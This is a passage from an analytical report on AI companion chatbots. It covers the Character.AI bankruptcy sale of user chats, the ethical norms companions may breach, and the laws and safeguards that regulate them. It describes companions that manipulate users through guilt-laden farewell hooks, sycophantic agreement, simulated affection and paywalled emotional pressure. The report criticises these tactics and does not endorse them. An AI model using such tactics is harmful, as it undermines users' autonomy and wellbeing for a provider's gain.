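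The company filed a 48-page form contract for buyers on 5 November. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract contained none of the nine conditions. On 14 November Character Technologies chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated in Delaware the day before. The company asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made the company name the backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors.

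The contract signed on 16 November added statements by Character Technologies about users' consent and age checks, but these expired when the sale closed. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that the buyer made no commitments on privacy or safety after the sale. The contract also required a court order that let the chats move without fresh consent and protected the buyer from claims over earlier conversations.

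By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. They asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data.

### Which promise counts?

Much of the dispute is about what Character.AI had told its users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the attorneys general quote the statement "we do not sell personal information" from the company's privacy policy. The company replied that the policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Both sides could be right, since privacy policies often rule out selling data in normal business but allow its transfer to a new owner.

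The difference matters in US bankruptcy law. A company whose policy forbids giving personal data to outsiders can sell the data only if the sale complies with the policy, or if a privacy ombudsman has been appointed and the court has approved the sale. The judge did not at first require an ombudsman, but one took up the role on 18 November. The ombudsman advises the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy but cannot block the sale.

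If the policy permitted the transfer, the sale would not be a privacy breach under its written terms, but a user who had relied on a "therapist" that promised secrecy would still have good reason to feel betrayed.

### The auction and what happens to the chats

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration, for a total of more than $32 million. The $10 million reported in many articles was the opening bid. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's technology, but the licence does not include the app or chat histories.

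The $32 million covers the brand, the app and the AI models as well as the chats. Character Technologies insists in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it is not selling user data to a data buyer. Adults' accounts and chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using them, while under-18s' accounts and data would not be transferred. If the court order includes this exclusion, it would be a real gain for the states, whose objection described a sale that included minors' chats.

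The exclusion may still miss many children. The states told the court that Character.AI had lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and had probably recorded many minors as adults. Leaving chats out of the sale also doesn't remove what the company's models learned from them. Jones points to earlier cases where the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly collected data, including data from children.

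For adults, the privacy risk depends largely on what the buyer later does with the chats. The company says that Smirks and Pangs is committed to high privacy standards, but its announcement describes no binding limit on reusing or reselling the chats. According to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America has warned that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit them. There is no evidence that the buyer plans this.

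The sale was still awaiting approval on 6 December, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. Judge Brendan Shannon had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

### How the harms could compound

A breach could isolate someone who already had few people to confide in. The best evidence that leaked confidences cause serious harm comes from human therapy. In 2020 a criminal published stolen notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and demanded money from thousands of its patients. An AI companion's records can be just as revealing, and often describe relatives and friends who might read them. Folk and Dunn found that feeling less connected predicts later chatbot use, so someone whose friends had read her chats might plausibly withdraw from those friends and rely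 more on AI. But this inference combines findings about different people, and a breach could also make her stop using chatbots permanently.

Dependence could also keep people with a provider that has leaked their data. An ordinary customer loses little by deleting an account after a leak, but a dependent user would lose the companion, and the grief that followed changes to Replika and ChatGPT shows how painful that can be. Character.AI's adult users face a similar choice now, since they can keep their characters and chat histories only by letting a new owner take them over. To show that attachment keeps people from leaving, researchers would need to compare how many attached and unattached users quit after the same breach.

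More researchers have studied whether personal data make AI more persuasive, but their results are mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a topic with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human's.

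A much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Personalising the arguments raised persuasion by less than one percentage point on average, while training models to persuade and telling them to fill their arguments with information had larger effects.

Both projects covered social or political questions and used far less intimate data than a companion holds. A record of someone's fears might not help much in an argument about taxes, but it could help a fraudster choose which emergency to invent, or help a provider choose what to say when a user tries to leave. These uses are still an inference. The farewell hook tested by De Freitas and colleagues delayed people's departure after only five minutes of chat, so manipulation can work without a detailed record.

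### When nothing leaks

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in January 2026. According to Mondaq, the state alleges that the company reused people's data to tune its model and concealed important facts about its collection and use of children's data. If the allegations are true, the company misused the data whether or not any outsider ever read a chat.

People who never used the chatbot can also lose privacy. A user may describe a friend's abortion or a colleague's drinking, and that person has no account to delete or settings to change. Providers usually make privacy promises only to their users.

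Perfect security would not prevent emotional dependence or value distortion either. If the stranger had never got into her account, Ruta would still have become dependent and cut off her sister, and the company would still have a record of her sister's debts.

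## Which ethical norms are violated

A person can be harmed without being wronged. Ruta could have become dependent on a chatbot even if its provider had taken every reasonable care, as some people come to depend on a patient friend. To call a harm a wrong, we have to name a norm and the party that broke it. Philosophers who write about AI companions mostly appeal to autonomy, honesty, avoiding harm and doing good, dignity, fairness and privacy. Sometimes the same practice is acceptable under one of these norms but not under another.

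### Autonomy

Autonomy is the capacity to make one's own choices for reasons one can endorse. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes three ways of influencing a choice. Persuasion appeals openly to someone's judgment with arguments or incentives. Coercion removes every acceptable alternative, but the victim knows what is happening. Manipulation is influence that is intentional and hidden. It steers a decision without the person's awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness. Targeting one person's particular weaknesses makes manipulation worse but is not essential to it.

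Susser and colleagues give two examples involving a martini lover who ought not to drink. In one, friends parade martinis in front of her. She knows they are tempting her, so the decision remains hers. In the other, friends secretly arrange for her to see articles about alcohol and weight gain, and she decides to stay sober. Susser and colleagues call only the second case manipulation, even though she agrees that she shouldn't drink. In their view, manipulation infringes autonomy even when it leads to a better choice.

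By this definition, some of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues call manipulative don't qualify as manipulation. When a companion claims to need the user, she can see the pressure, and Susser and colleagues don't count open guilt trips as manipulation, though some philosophers they discuss do. They don't count Uber's messages urging drivers to stay on the road either. The hook fits their definition better, because the user doesn't know that its purpose is to keep her in the conversation.

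The emotional pleas arguably still count as hidden influence, because Susser and colleagues also treat influence as hidden when it undermines assumptions that people normally rely on. Smokers assume that health officials put graphic warnings on cigarette packs to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings, the influence would be hidden even though the warnings were visible. Similarly, a user who reads "I'll miss you" responds to what looks like a companion's feeling, but the company may have kept the line because it lengthens sessions.

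A user's consent excuses a provider only if she knows about the specific tactic, can turn it off and can resist it once she knows. A woman who asks for a clingy fictional partner, understands how it works and can switch it off has chosen the influence. Knowing in general that apps compete for attention is a much weaker basis for consent, since it doesn't let her identify which sentence is influencing her. Susser and colleagues think that people who become aware of an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. The hook did hold people less when they perceived an intent to manipulate them, but warnings about biased writing suggestions did not reduce the suggestions' effect on opinions, so awareness doesn't always restore control.

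Sycophancy is harder to classify because it may be an accident of training, although a company can no longer call it an accident after measuring its effect and deciding to keep it. Accidental influence is not manipulation on this account, but it can still weaken autonomy. Autonomy requires the ability to deliberate (competence) and the ability to reflect on one's values and endorse them (authenticity). Susser and colleagues add that people learn to reflect by living with others. A chatbot that agrees with everything offers none of the objections that would prompt reflection.

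A charge of manipulation needs evidence of intent, which transcripts rarely provide. It is also hard to prove that a tactic changed a particular user's decision. Susser and colleagues recommend judging the practice instead, by asking whether the company tried to hide the influence, aimed it at a weakness and targeted it at individuals. Internal documents and product tests could provide evidence on all three points.

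### Honesty

Robert Sparrow made the case against simulated affection long before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. At the time, Sony was selling a robot dog, AIBO, as a companion with real emotions, and some researchers hoped that robot pets would comfort lonely old people. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, argues in steps:

1. Real pets are good company because they have experiences of their own and can share ours.
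2. Robots have no experiences.
3. Someone who gets the same comfort from a robot must believe, at least subconsciously, that it cares about them.
4. People have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and they breach it when they devote time and energy to a worthless relationship.
5. Designers who intend or foresee this delusion do wrong.

Most of the blame falls on the designers. Sparrow considers deluded owners foolish or misguided, and thinks "unethical" may be too dramatic a word for them.

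He also disputes the claim that comfort is good wherever it comes from. He imagines connecting elderly people in a drab nursing home to a virtual reality full of parties and skiing trips. He thinks few people would find this an acceptable response to the residents' isolation, even if the residents agreed to it. If only feelings mattered, it would be simpler to give them antidepressants or opiates.

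John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, defends friendship with machines. In an early essay published by IEET, he points out that nobody has direct access to a friend's mind. We judge that friends care about us by how they behave, so a machine that behaved just as well would give us the same evidence. He calls this view ethical behaviourism. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Ethical Behaviourism and the Moral Risks of Human-Robot Relationships* (2021), he explains that it is a claim about evidence and doesn't reduce minds to behaviour. He also suggests stricter tests where a false attribution would be a serious mistake. The strictest would require a machine to match a human in many ways, across different situations and in repeated tests.

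Danaher's *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) argues that robots can plausibly be "virtue friends" in Aristotle's sense of friends who share values and make each other better people. Even if they can't, Danaher argues, they could still be friends of pleasure or usefulness, which Aristotle also recognised. Such friendships, like that between regular tennis partners, don't have to be mutual to be worth having.

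In a later paper, *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher separates three kinds of deception. A machine can misrepresent the outside world, signal a feeling or ability it lacks, or conceal an ability it has, as when a robot turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. Danaher thinks that signalling a missing feeling is mostly not deception, while concealing an ability is a form of betrayal. Applied to AI companions, this view would excuse most cases of "I missed you" but condemn a "therapist" character that promises secrecy while the company stores every message.

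Behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling in a chatbot than in a person. Developers train chatbots to give replies that people like, so affectionate replies would appear with or without any feeling behind them. Kirk and colleagues could make the same model warmer or more reserved by changing one number. Replika's characters also turned cold overnight after an update, which counts against the idea that they behave consistently across situations. Danaher's main argument therefore supports friendship with a possible future machine better than friendship with today's companions. His fallback argument still holds, because people can enjoy a shared activity, such as tennis, with a partner who doesn't love them.

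Sparrow's argument is weakest at the third step. Weizenbaum's secretary and the woman travelling alone both knew they were talking to a program, yet the secretary wanted privacy with it and the traveller felt less lonely. Sparrow could say that both were deceived subconsciously, but that is hard to test. Danaher also cites Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who argue that human-like cues trigger emotions directly, without any false belief.

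Both philosophers may be right about different users. Hornsby distinguishes deluded users, who believe that a robot is their friend, from users who knowingly play at friendship. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that machines can create false beliefs without anyone intending it, and that this is wrong when it harms individuals or society. The case against simulated affection thus depends on how many users hold such beliefs and whether they fare worse than users who don't, which researchers could study by asking users.

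### Avoiding harm and doing good

Providers should avoid causing harm and do good where they can. These two norms conflict if companions give many people mild relief but severely harm a few.

Simple addition tends to favour the many. Suppose that a companion gives each of a million users 20 better evenings a year, and that one user a year dies because of it, losing 50 years of life. If a better evening is worth a hundredth of a day of life, then:

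benefit = 1,000,000 × 20 × 0.01 = 200,000 days

harm = 50 × 365 = 18,250 days

With these invented numbers, the benefit is about eleven times the harm, and almost any popular product would pass such a test. Some philosophers reject this kind of sum. They would argue that each user gains at most 20 pleasant evenings, which is trivial compared with a death, and that this pleasure does nothing for the person who dies. But societies regularly accept similar trades, for instance when they allow fast roads.

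The sum can also come out differently if the current design is compared with a safer one, since a provider rarely has to choose between its current design and no product at all. Suppose a safer design would prevent the death and still give each user 19 of the 20 better evenings. The riskier design is then worse even by simple addition, because the extra evening per user is worth 10,000 days in total and the death takes away 18,250.

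In Kirk and colleagues' trial, extra warmth increased separation distress without a detectable gain in emotional or social health. Farewell hooks added no enjoyment. Features like these offer little benefit to weigh against even a small risk. Banning companions altogether would deprive people of more, since a short conversation with one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger did.

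Relieving loneliness may also do hidden harm. Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, considers both the benefits and the dangers of companions and warns that the discomfort of loneliness shapes people in ways they don't recognise. If that discomfort pushes people to seek each other out, as hunger pushes them to eat, removing it could leave them content and isolated. The surveys and trials so far provide only weak evidence that companions reduce human contact.

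Nobody knows how often companions cause severe harm, so nobody can complete the calculation for a real product. Comparing two designs is easier because a trial can measure the difference between them, but the trial would have to be very large to detect a difference in rare harms such as suicide.

### Dignity

Immanuel Kant held that people have dignity, not a price, and that nobody should treat another person merely as a means. Susser and colleagues note that manipulation violates this principle. Critics of AI companions apply the principle to the business as a whole. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel Companionship*, accuse companies of exploiting loneliness and turning intimacy into a commodity. *LLM friends are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* (2026) calls chatbot "friends" hostile because they undermine the user's overall interests while advancing those of a company that profits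 from loneliness. Arnet observes that demand for companions depends on loneliness, even when they relieve it.

Arnet's observation proves little by itself, because selling people something they need doesn't insult them. Bakers rely on hunger, therapists charge for their attention, and one of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought his companion was well worth $40. The objection becomes serious if the seller profits from prolonging the need. A doctor who kept patients ill so that he could go on billing them would be treating them merely as means. The companion that blocked a woman during arguments until she paid for more messages comes close to this, if the company designed it to do so.

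Sparrow argues more broadly that robot companions privatise the care of lonely old people, because families buy a device and the community doesn't have to do anything. Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* reports his more recent argument that companions offer only an illusion of social connection and may deepen isolation. Danaher replies in the IEET essay that nobody is likely to force people to live with only machines for company. He adds that if a machine took over some of the care, an old person and her relatives could meet on more equal terms. That is possible, but relatives could also use the machine as a reason to visit less.

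Baggot bases the objection on Catholic teaching, which holds that people find fulfilment through relationships with God and their neighbours. On this view, a user could be content with simulated intimacy and still not find fulfilment in it. Readers who don't share the theology need another reason to overrule the user's judgment of her own life.

To show that companies commodify loneliness in the objectionable sense, critics would need evidence that revenue rises when users do worse. The companies know who pays, so they could check this by asking users about their human contact over time and seeing whether people who regain friends become less profitable. The claim of hostility also requires that users' interests suffer overall, and the month-long trials found no average loss of well-being.

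### Fairness

Fairness sometimes calls for unequal treatment, because people are not equally able to protect themselves. Susser and colleagues distinguish the vulnerability all humans share from vulnerabilities that come from someone's social position or history, and note that these can make each other worse.

Providers owe special care to minors, isolated people and people in crisis, but the reasons differ, and so should the protections. A child is still forming her values and can't consent as an adult can. A provider can keep children out of sexual role-play altogether. An isolated adult can consent, but she has few people to contradict the companion and loses more by leaving it. A provider can make it easy for her to leave and support her other relationships. A person in crisis may usually have good judgment but temporarily lose it. A provider can direct her quickly to human help.

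*Perceived AGI* (2026), whose author operates a companion platform, says that nobody should use its methods for building attachment on minors without age-appropriate safeguards, on users who show signs of acute crisis or compulsive dependence, or with deceptive romantic or therapeutic claims. It also rules out making money from emotional intensity without disclosure, and sending unprompted messages that users can't turn off. It is encouraging that someone in the business accepts these limits, although they are easy to write down.

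The main objection is paternalism. In the survey of Japanese adults, companion use was most strongly linked with well-being among the loneliest, so excluding them could take support from the people with the fewest alternatives. Children may also benefit. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (2022) argues that robots can't be virtue friends but can let children exercise ethical and intellectual virtues. These are good reasons to adapt companions to vulnerable users instead of excluding them, but they don't justify offering everyone the same product.

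Providers also have to identify vulnerable users. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are in crisis, and software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 90 people correctly and 495 by mistake, so about 85% of those it flags are not in crisis. Providers can reasonably use such software to decide whom to offer a helpline number, but it is too inaccurate to justify closing accounts.

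Detecting distress creates a second problem, because the same information can be used to exploit the user. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless", and said advertisers could use this information. Facebook denied offering such targeting. Susser and colleagues consider the practice clearly manipulative if it took place. A provider that scans chats for signs of distress should therefore use the results only to protect the user, and outsiders should be able to check that it does.

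### Privacy

Under Nissenbaum's (2004) theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For example, many people wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would object if she sold them to a marketing company (*Privacy*, Bit by Bit). This theory explains what went wrong when the stranger got into Ruta's account better than the common view of privacy as secrecy does, because Ruta had already told the chatbot about her drinking.

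Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that the theory of contextual integrity has two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may properly reveal in a setting, so a patient discusses her physical condition, but not her salary, with a doctor. Norms of distribution cover where the information may go next. Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five features in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. The table applies these features to Ruta's chats, supposing her provider sold the chats to a marketer.

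| Feature | When Ruta confides | When the provider sells |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ruta | The provider |
| Recipient | The chatbot and its provider | A marketer |
| Subject | Ruta and her sister | Ruta and her sister |
| Type of information | Drinking, family debts | Drinking, family debts |
| Condition of sharing | In confidence, for support | For payment |

The information stays the same, but the sender, the recipient and the condition all change. The theory also explains why Ruta's sister has a complaint. The information is about her too, but she never sent it or agreed to any terms.

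A provider can reply that Ruta accepted a privacy policy. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that consent can't justify so much, because nobody can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. Few Character.AI users, for example, can have foreseen a bankruptcy auction. Nissenbaum wants substantive norms for each setting that limit what companies may collect and pass on.

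It is harder to say which setting a companion belongs to. A chat could resemble therapy, a diary, a letter to a friend or a shop order, and people have not had time to settle on norms for it. If a character presents itself as a therapist, the provider benefits from the trust people place in therapy, so it should fairly clearly keep what users say confidential, as a therapist would. General chatbots are more difficult because people use them for both spreadsheets and confessions. Existing norms don't settle every case either, since some are bad and some new uses of information are good. Researchers could help clarify what is acceptable by surveying users, describing a flow of information and changing one of its five features at a time to see whether users still accept it.

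### What does a provider owe its users?

These norms apply to any company, but some philosophers argue that companion providers have extra duties because of the relationships they invite. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) starts from the provider's power over the companion. A companion seems to be one side of a two-person relationship, but the provider decides how it behaves, can change it at will and can replace it mid-conversation. No outsider has this much power over a human friend. Parents who hire a nanny, for example, can set her hours and duties but can't rewrite her temperament. When a companion changes, the user can only complain to the companion, which did not make the decision.

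The first part of Lange's argument is that anyone who deliberately leads another person to rely on them takes on duties about that reliance. A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust can't later excuse herself by saying that she never promised anything, or by pointing to a disclaimer in the contract. If her firm scripted the approach, the firm has duties too. Companion providers similarly design memory, warmth and personal attention to produce reliance, and they benefit from it.

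Lange also argues that a provider would do something wrong even if it gave notice of every change and paid fair compensation, because it would be inviting people to expect commitment and continuity while keeping the power to end both. Lange doesn't think the problem goes away when users know the companion isn't human, because their expectations come from months of attentive conversation. The wrong is "pro tanto", meaning it counts against the design but other considerations can outweigh it. A company that profits has a weaker excuse than a charity would.

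Novelists also control characters that readers love. Lange's answer is that novels don't build expectations of a personal relationship through sustained two-way exchange.

The first part of the argument is stronger than the second. A user can expect permanence without being entitled to it, and an adult who has read about the Replika update has some reason not to expect it. Continuity can also conflict with safety, since the GPT-4o model that users mourned had flattered them. Lange accepts that providers needn't maintain a relationship forever, but argues that they mustn't cultivate reliance while withholding the protection it calls for. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists further risks to users. A company can reset a companion to an earlier state, erasing what it remembered, and may handicap older companions to sell upgrades. Someone who copies a companion without permission could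 use the copy to threaten its user.

The norms that apply to an AI companion depend on which human relationship sets the standard. A friend's duties rest on caring about a particular person for her own sake, which a company with millions of users can't do. Therapists have duties of competence, confidentiality and ending treatment carefully. These duties suit a product sold as therapy but would be excessive for a chatbot that someone confides in once.

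The best model for a provider's duty to users is that of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who must put another person's interests ahead of their own within a defined area. This duty requires no affection, and the provider could still charge for the service. It would rule out messages designed to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, as well as selling intimate chats to marketers, and it would require fair warning before a companion is withdrawn. Fiduciaries do need some idea of what is good for their clients, and companion users may want things that are bad for them. The duty should also grow with the reliance that the provider encourages, so it would be light for a spreadsheet assistant and heavy for an app marketed as a partner.

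### Whose values do official texts protect?

Governments and companies have written norms for AI that are separate from binding law. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which its 193 member states adopted, calls for government guidelines on how people interact with robots, particularly chatbots and companion robots for children and adults. It also warns against using AI to exploit cognitive biases and says people should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a machine and to refuse the interaction.

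In the same year, an expert committee under China's science ministry published the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. Under these norms, people should have full power to make their own decisions and be free to leave an interaction with AI at any time. Companions that resist a user's goodbye violate this norm. China's 2023 rules on science ethics required outside experts to review human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour or emotions, as well as algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. Its 2026 measures set up ethics review specifically for AI. These reviews take place before release, when a company can still change a design without hurting users who have become attached.

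Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. One test the constitution offers for manipulation is whether Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, which is close to Susser and colleagues' idea of hidden influence. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, and forbids steering users by manipulating them or concealing relevant facts.

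Both company texts mainly govern what the model does in conversation. They leave prices, advertising and the withdrawal of old models to the company, so they don't address the power that worries Lange. They also don't bind the makers of PolyBuzz or Talkie.

The texts differ most over values. The two companies give most weight to the individual's own judgment, within limits the companies set. UNESCO makes human rights the limit. China's 2021 norms also mention human rights and shared human values, but add national or regional ethics and give priority to the public interest. Binding Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

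Protecting each person's values can conflict with protecting values set by a state. Suppose that a woman brought up to put her family first spends months reading and arguing with a chatbot, and concludes that she may live as she likes. If she would stand by this after hearing the best objections, her values have changed without distortion. An official who regards family duty as a public value might still say that the chatbot had corrupted her. A chatbot that quietly steered every user towards the approved view of family would protect the state's values but violate its users' autonomy. Hidden steering can be wrong even if the result is better, as the second martini case shows.

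Defenders of state-set values can fairly answer that individual judgment is not neutral. A private company decides how its chatbot handles moral questions, and someone who talks mostly to a flattering companion may come to endorse almost anything. Communities also have an interest in shared norms, such as those against cruelty, but they can argue for them openly in schools and public debate, where people can disagree. Reflective endorsement is a better standard than state-set values for judging whether a person's values have been distorted, but it needs limits to protect other people.

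### Matching harms to norms

Most of these charges hold only under certain conditions. When a harm violates several norms, more than one party may be responsible, because the provider, an outsider and the user can each violate a different one.

| Harm | Norms it violates | When the charge holds |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Avoiding harm, autonomy | The provider encourages reliance that it knows does the user little good |
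| Pressure at the goodbye | Autonomy, dignity | The provider hides the purpose or profits from keeping an unwilling user |
| Simulated affection | Honesty | The user believes the feeling is real, and this harms her |
| Value distortion | Autonomy, avoiding harm | The provider intends the effect, or knows of it and leaves it in place |
| Sudden change or loss of a companion | Avoiding harm, the duty created by reliance | The provider cultivated attachment and gave no fair warning or help |
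| Fraud through a companion persona | Honesty, autonomy, dignity, avoiding harm | In every case |
| Encouraging a user's plan to hurt someone | Avoiding harm | The user acts on the plan, or the provider could have foreseen and prevented the encouragement |
| Harm to minors, isolated people or people in crisis | Fairness, avoiding harm | The provider ignores a vulnerability that it knows about or could reasonably detect |
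| Privacy breach | Privacy, and honesty if the companion promised secrecy | Information flows in a way that the norms of the original setting exclude |

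## Safeguards and laws, and whether they work

Companies and governments can try to prevent these harms at five points: how the model replies, how the product is designed, who may use it, what happens to the chats, and who pays when something goes wrong. Most of the laws are less than two years old, and two important ones start only in 2027, so researchers know much less about the laws' effects than about their requirements.

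### Testing models for reliance and flattery

A laboratory tests for emotional reliance by defining a good reply, collecting conversations in which users rely heavily on the chatbot, and having clinicians or another model grade the replies. In October 2025 OpenAI published results from more than 1,000 such conversations. An updated GPT-5 replied as the company wanted in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people.

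OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test. Experts also don't fully agree on what a good reply is. Clinicians who graded replies for the company in conversations about mental health agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. An independent benchmark, *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), tested four models from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic with 368 prompts. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

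The simplest sycophancy tests give the model a false statement and count how often it agrees. Moral questions have no answer key, so *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, presents models with the same conflict from each side. In 48% of cases, models told both parties they were in the right. A model that told Ruta she owed her sister nothing, and then told the sister that Ruta had abandoned her, would fail this test regardless of which sister was right.

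These scores are about a year old or more, and the companies have since released newer models. The tests also grade replies, while attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial built up over weeks, so a score of 97% doesn't show how many users will become dependent. Researchers would have to run several models through both a benchmark and a long trial to see whether the benchmark predicts the trial's results. Early ratings may overstate how much developers lose by making models more reserved, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial warmed to the reserved chatbots over the month.

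### Reminders, notices and exits

Break reminders are easy to require, but evidence from online gambling suggests that most people ignore them. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) compared 200,000 slot-machine sessions from before a gambling site introduced a pop-up message with 200,000 from afterwards. The message appeared after 1,000 games in a row. It led a few more players to stop, but the great majority carried on.

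Many attached users would also never see a reminder that appears after two or three hours. Kirk and colleagues' participants became attached with five to ten minutes of use a day. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. That averages about 960 words a day, which most people could read and write in well under two hours.

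Notices telling users that they are talking to an AI help people who don't already know, but fraudsters won't display them. Most companion users do know, and knowing seems to change little. Companions still eased loneliness in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, and advice labelled as coming from AI still swayed people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

Notices might even do harm. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that reminding an isolated person that her companion isn't human may deepen her distress. If she turned to it because she had nobody else, the notice may remind her of that too. People also tend to be less afraid of disclosing things to a machine, so a notice could encourage them to confide more. Both concerns are extrapolations from related findings. A trial could test them by showing reminders to randomly chosen regular users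 and reporting the loneliest users' results separately.

The case is stronger for rules on how AI companions respond when users say goodbye. The farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people talking without adding to their enjoyment, so a ban would change users' behaviour without taking away anything they valued. However, no experiment has shown that a ban would prevent dependence.

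Referral to human help can work, depending on how the chatbot does it. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on Koko, an online support service. Some users in crisis got only a referral, while others first got help with their worries about contacting a crisis service. The second group was 23% more likely to report using one. Most of the laws require only a referral.

### China's Interim Measures

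China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide "continuous emotional interaction", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*. Providers may not cater to users so excessively that they induce dependence and harm users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions. Both bans protect adults as well as children. The same article of the Measures also forbids content that runs counter to core socialist values.

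Providers must not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion service. Providers must send a reminder to anyone who uses a service for more than two hours without a break. If a user seems overdependent, the provider must display a prominent notice that the content comes from AI. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not keep talking to hold them back.

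The Chinese government softened several requirements in its rules on AI companions after consulting on a draft. The draft required a human to take over when a user clearly raised self-harm. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) cites the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final version requires the provider to offer help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

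The largest companies responded by closing the features that let users build their own characters. Doubao and Qwen, China's two most popular AI apps, did so on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. The Measures don't ban companions for adults, so these companies went further than required. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the rules leave providers to judge what counts as sustained emotional interaction, and removing the characters was one way to avoid making that judgment.

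Users had about ten days' notice. Some lost characters modelled on dead relatives. Li cried for days and told Fu that she never got to say goodbye. Others uploaded their chat histories to different apps to try to rebuild their companions. The rules caused separation distress among the people they were meant to protect, at least in the short term. They require providers to announce a closure in advance but set no minimum notice period, and they don't require any help for users who are losing a companion.

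Many users may have moved to other apps. Smaller apps kept running, and ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. Maoxiang's minor mode offers only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. But Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the app "may" verify ages, and a child can register with an adult's phone or ID number.

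China's experience with video games is also a reason for caution. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play from around the time of China's 2019 limits on minors' gaming and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so they could have missed a drop among children.

### American and European rules

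American states have mostly required notices and crisis referrals for everyone, with stricter rules for minors. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found both requirements in all 12 state laws they compared. Oregon's law goes further by requiring the provider to intervene again, in a way based on clinical best practice, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting crisis information.

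California and New York passed the best-known laws on AI companions, then added much stricter ones for minors in autumn 2026. The European Union has no law specifically for AI companions, but its AI Act bans harmful manipulation by any AI system.

| Law | Applies from | Main requirements | Maximum penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | July 2026 | No induced dependence or emotional manipulation, two-hour reminder, unobstructed exit | RMB 200,000 (about $30,000), plus suspension |
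| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | AI notice where users could be misled, crisis referral, three-hour reminder for known minors | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
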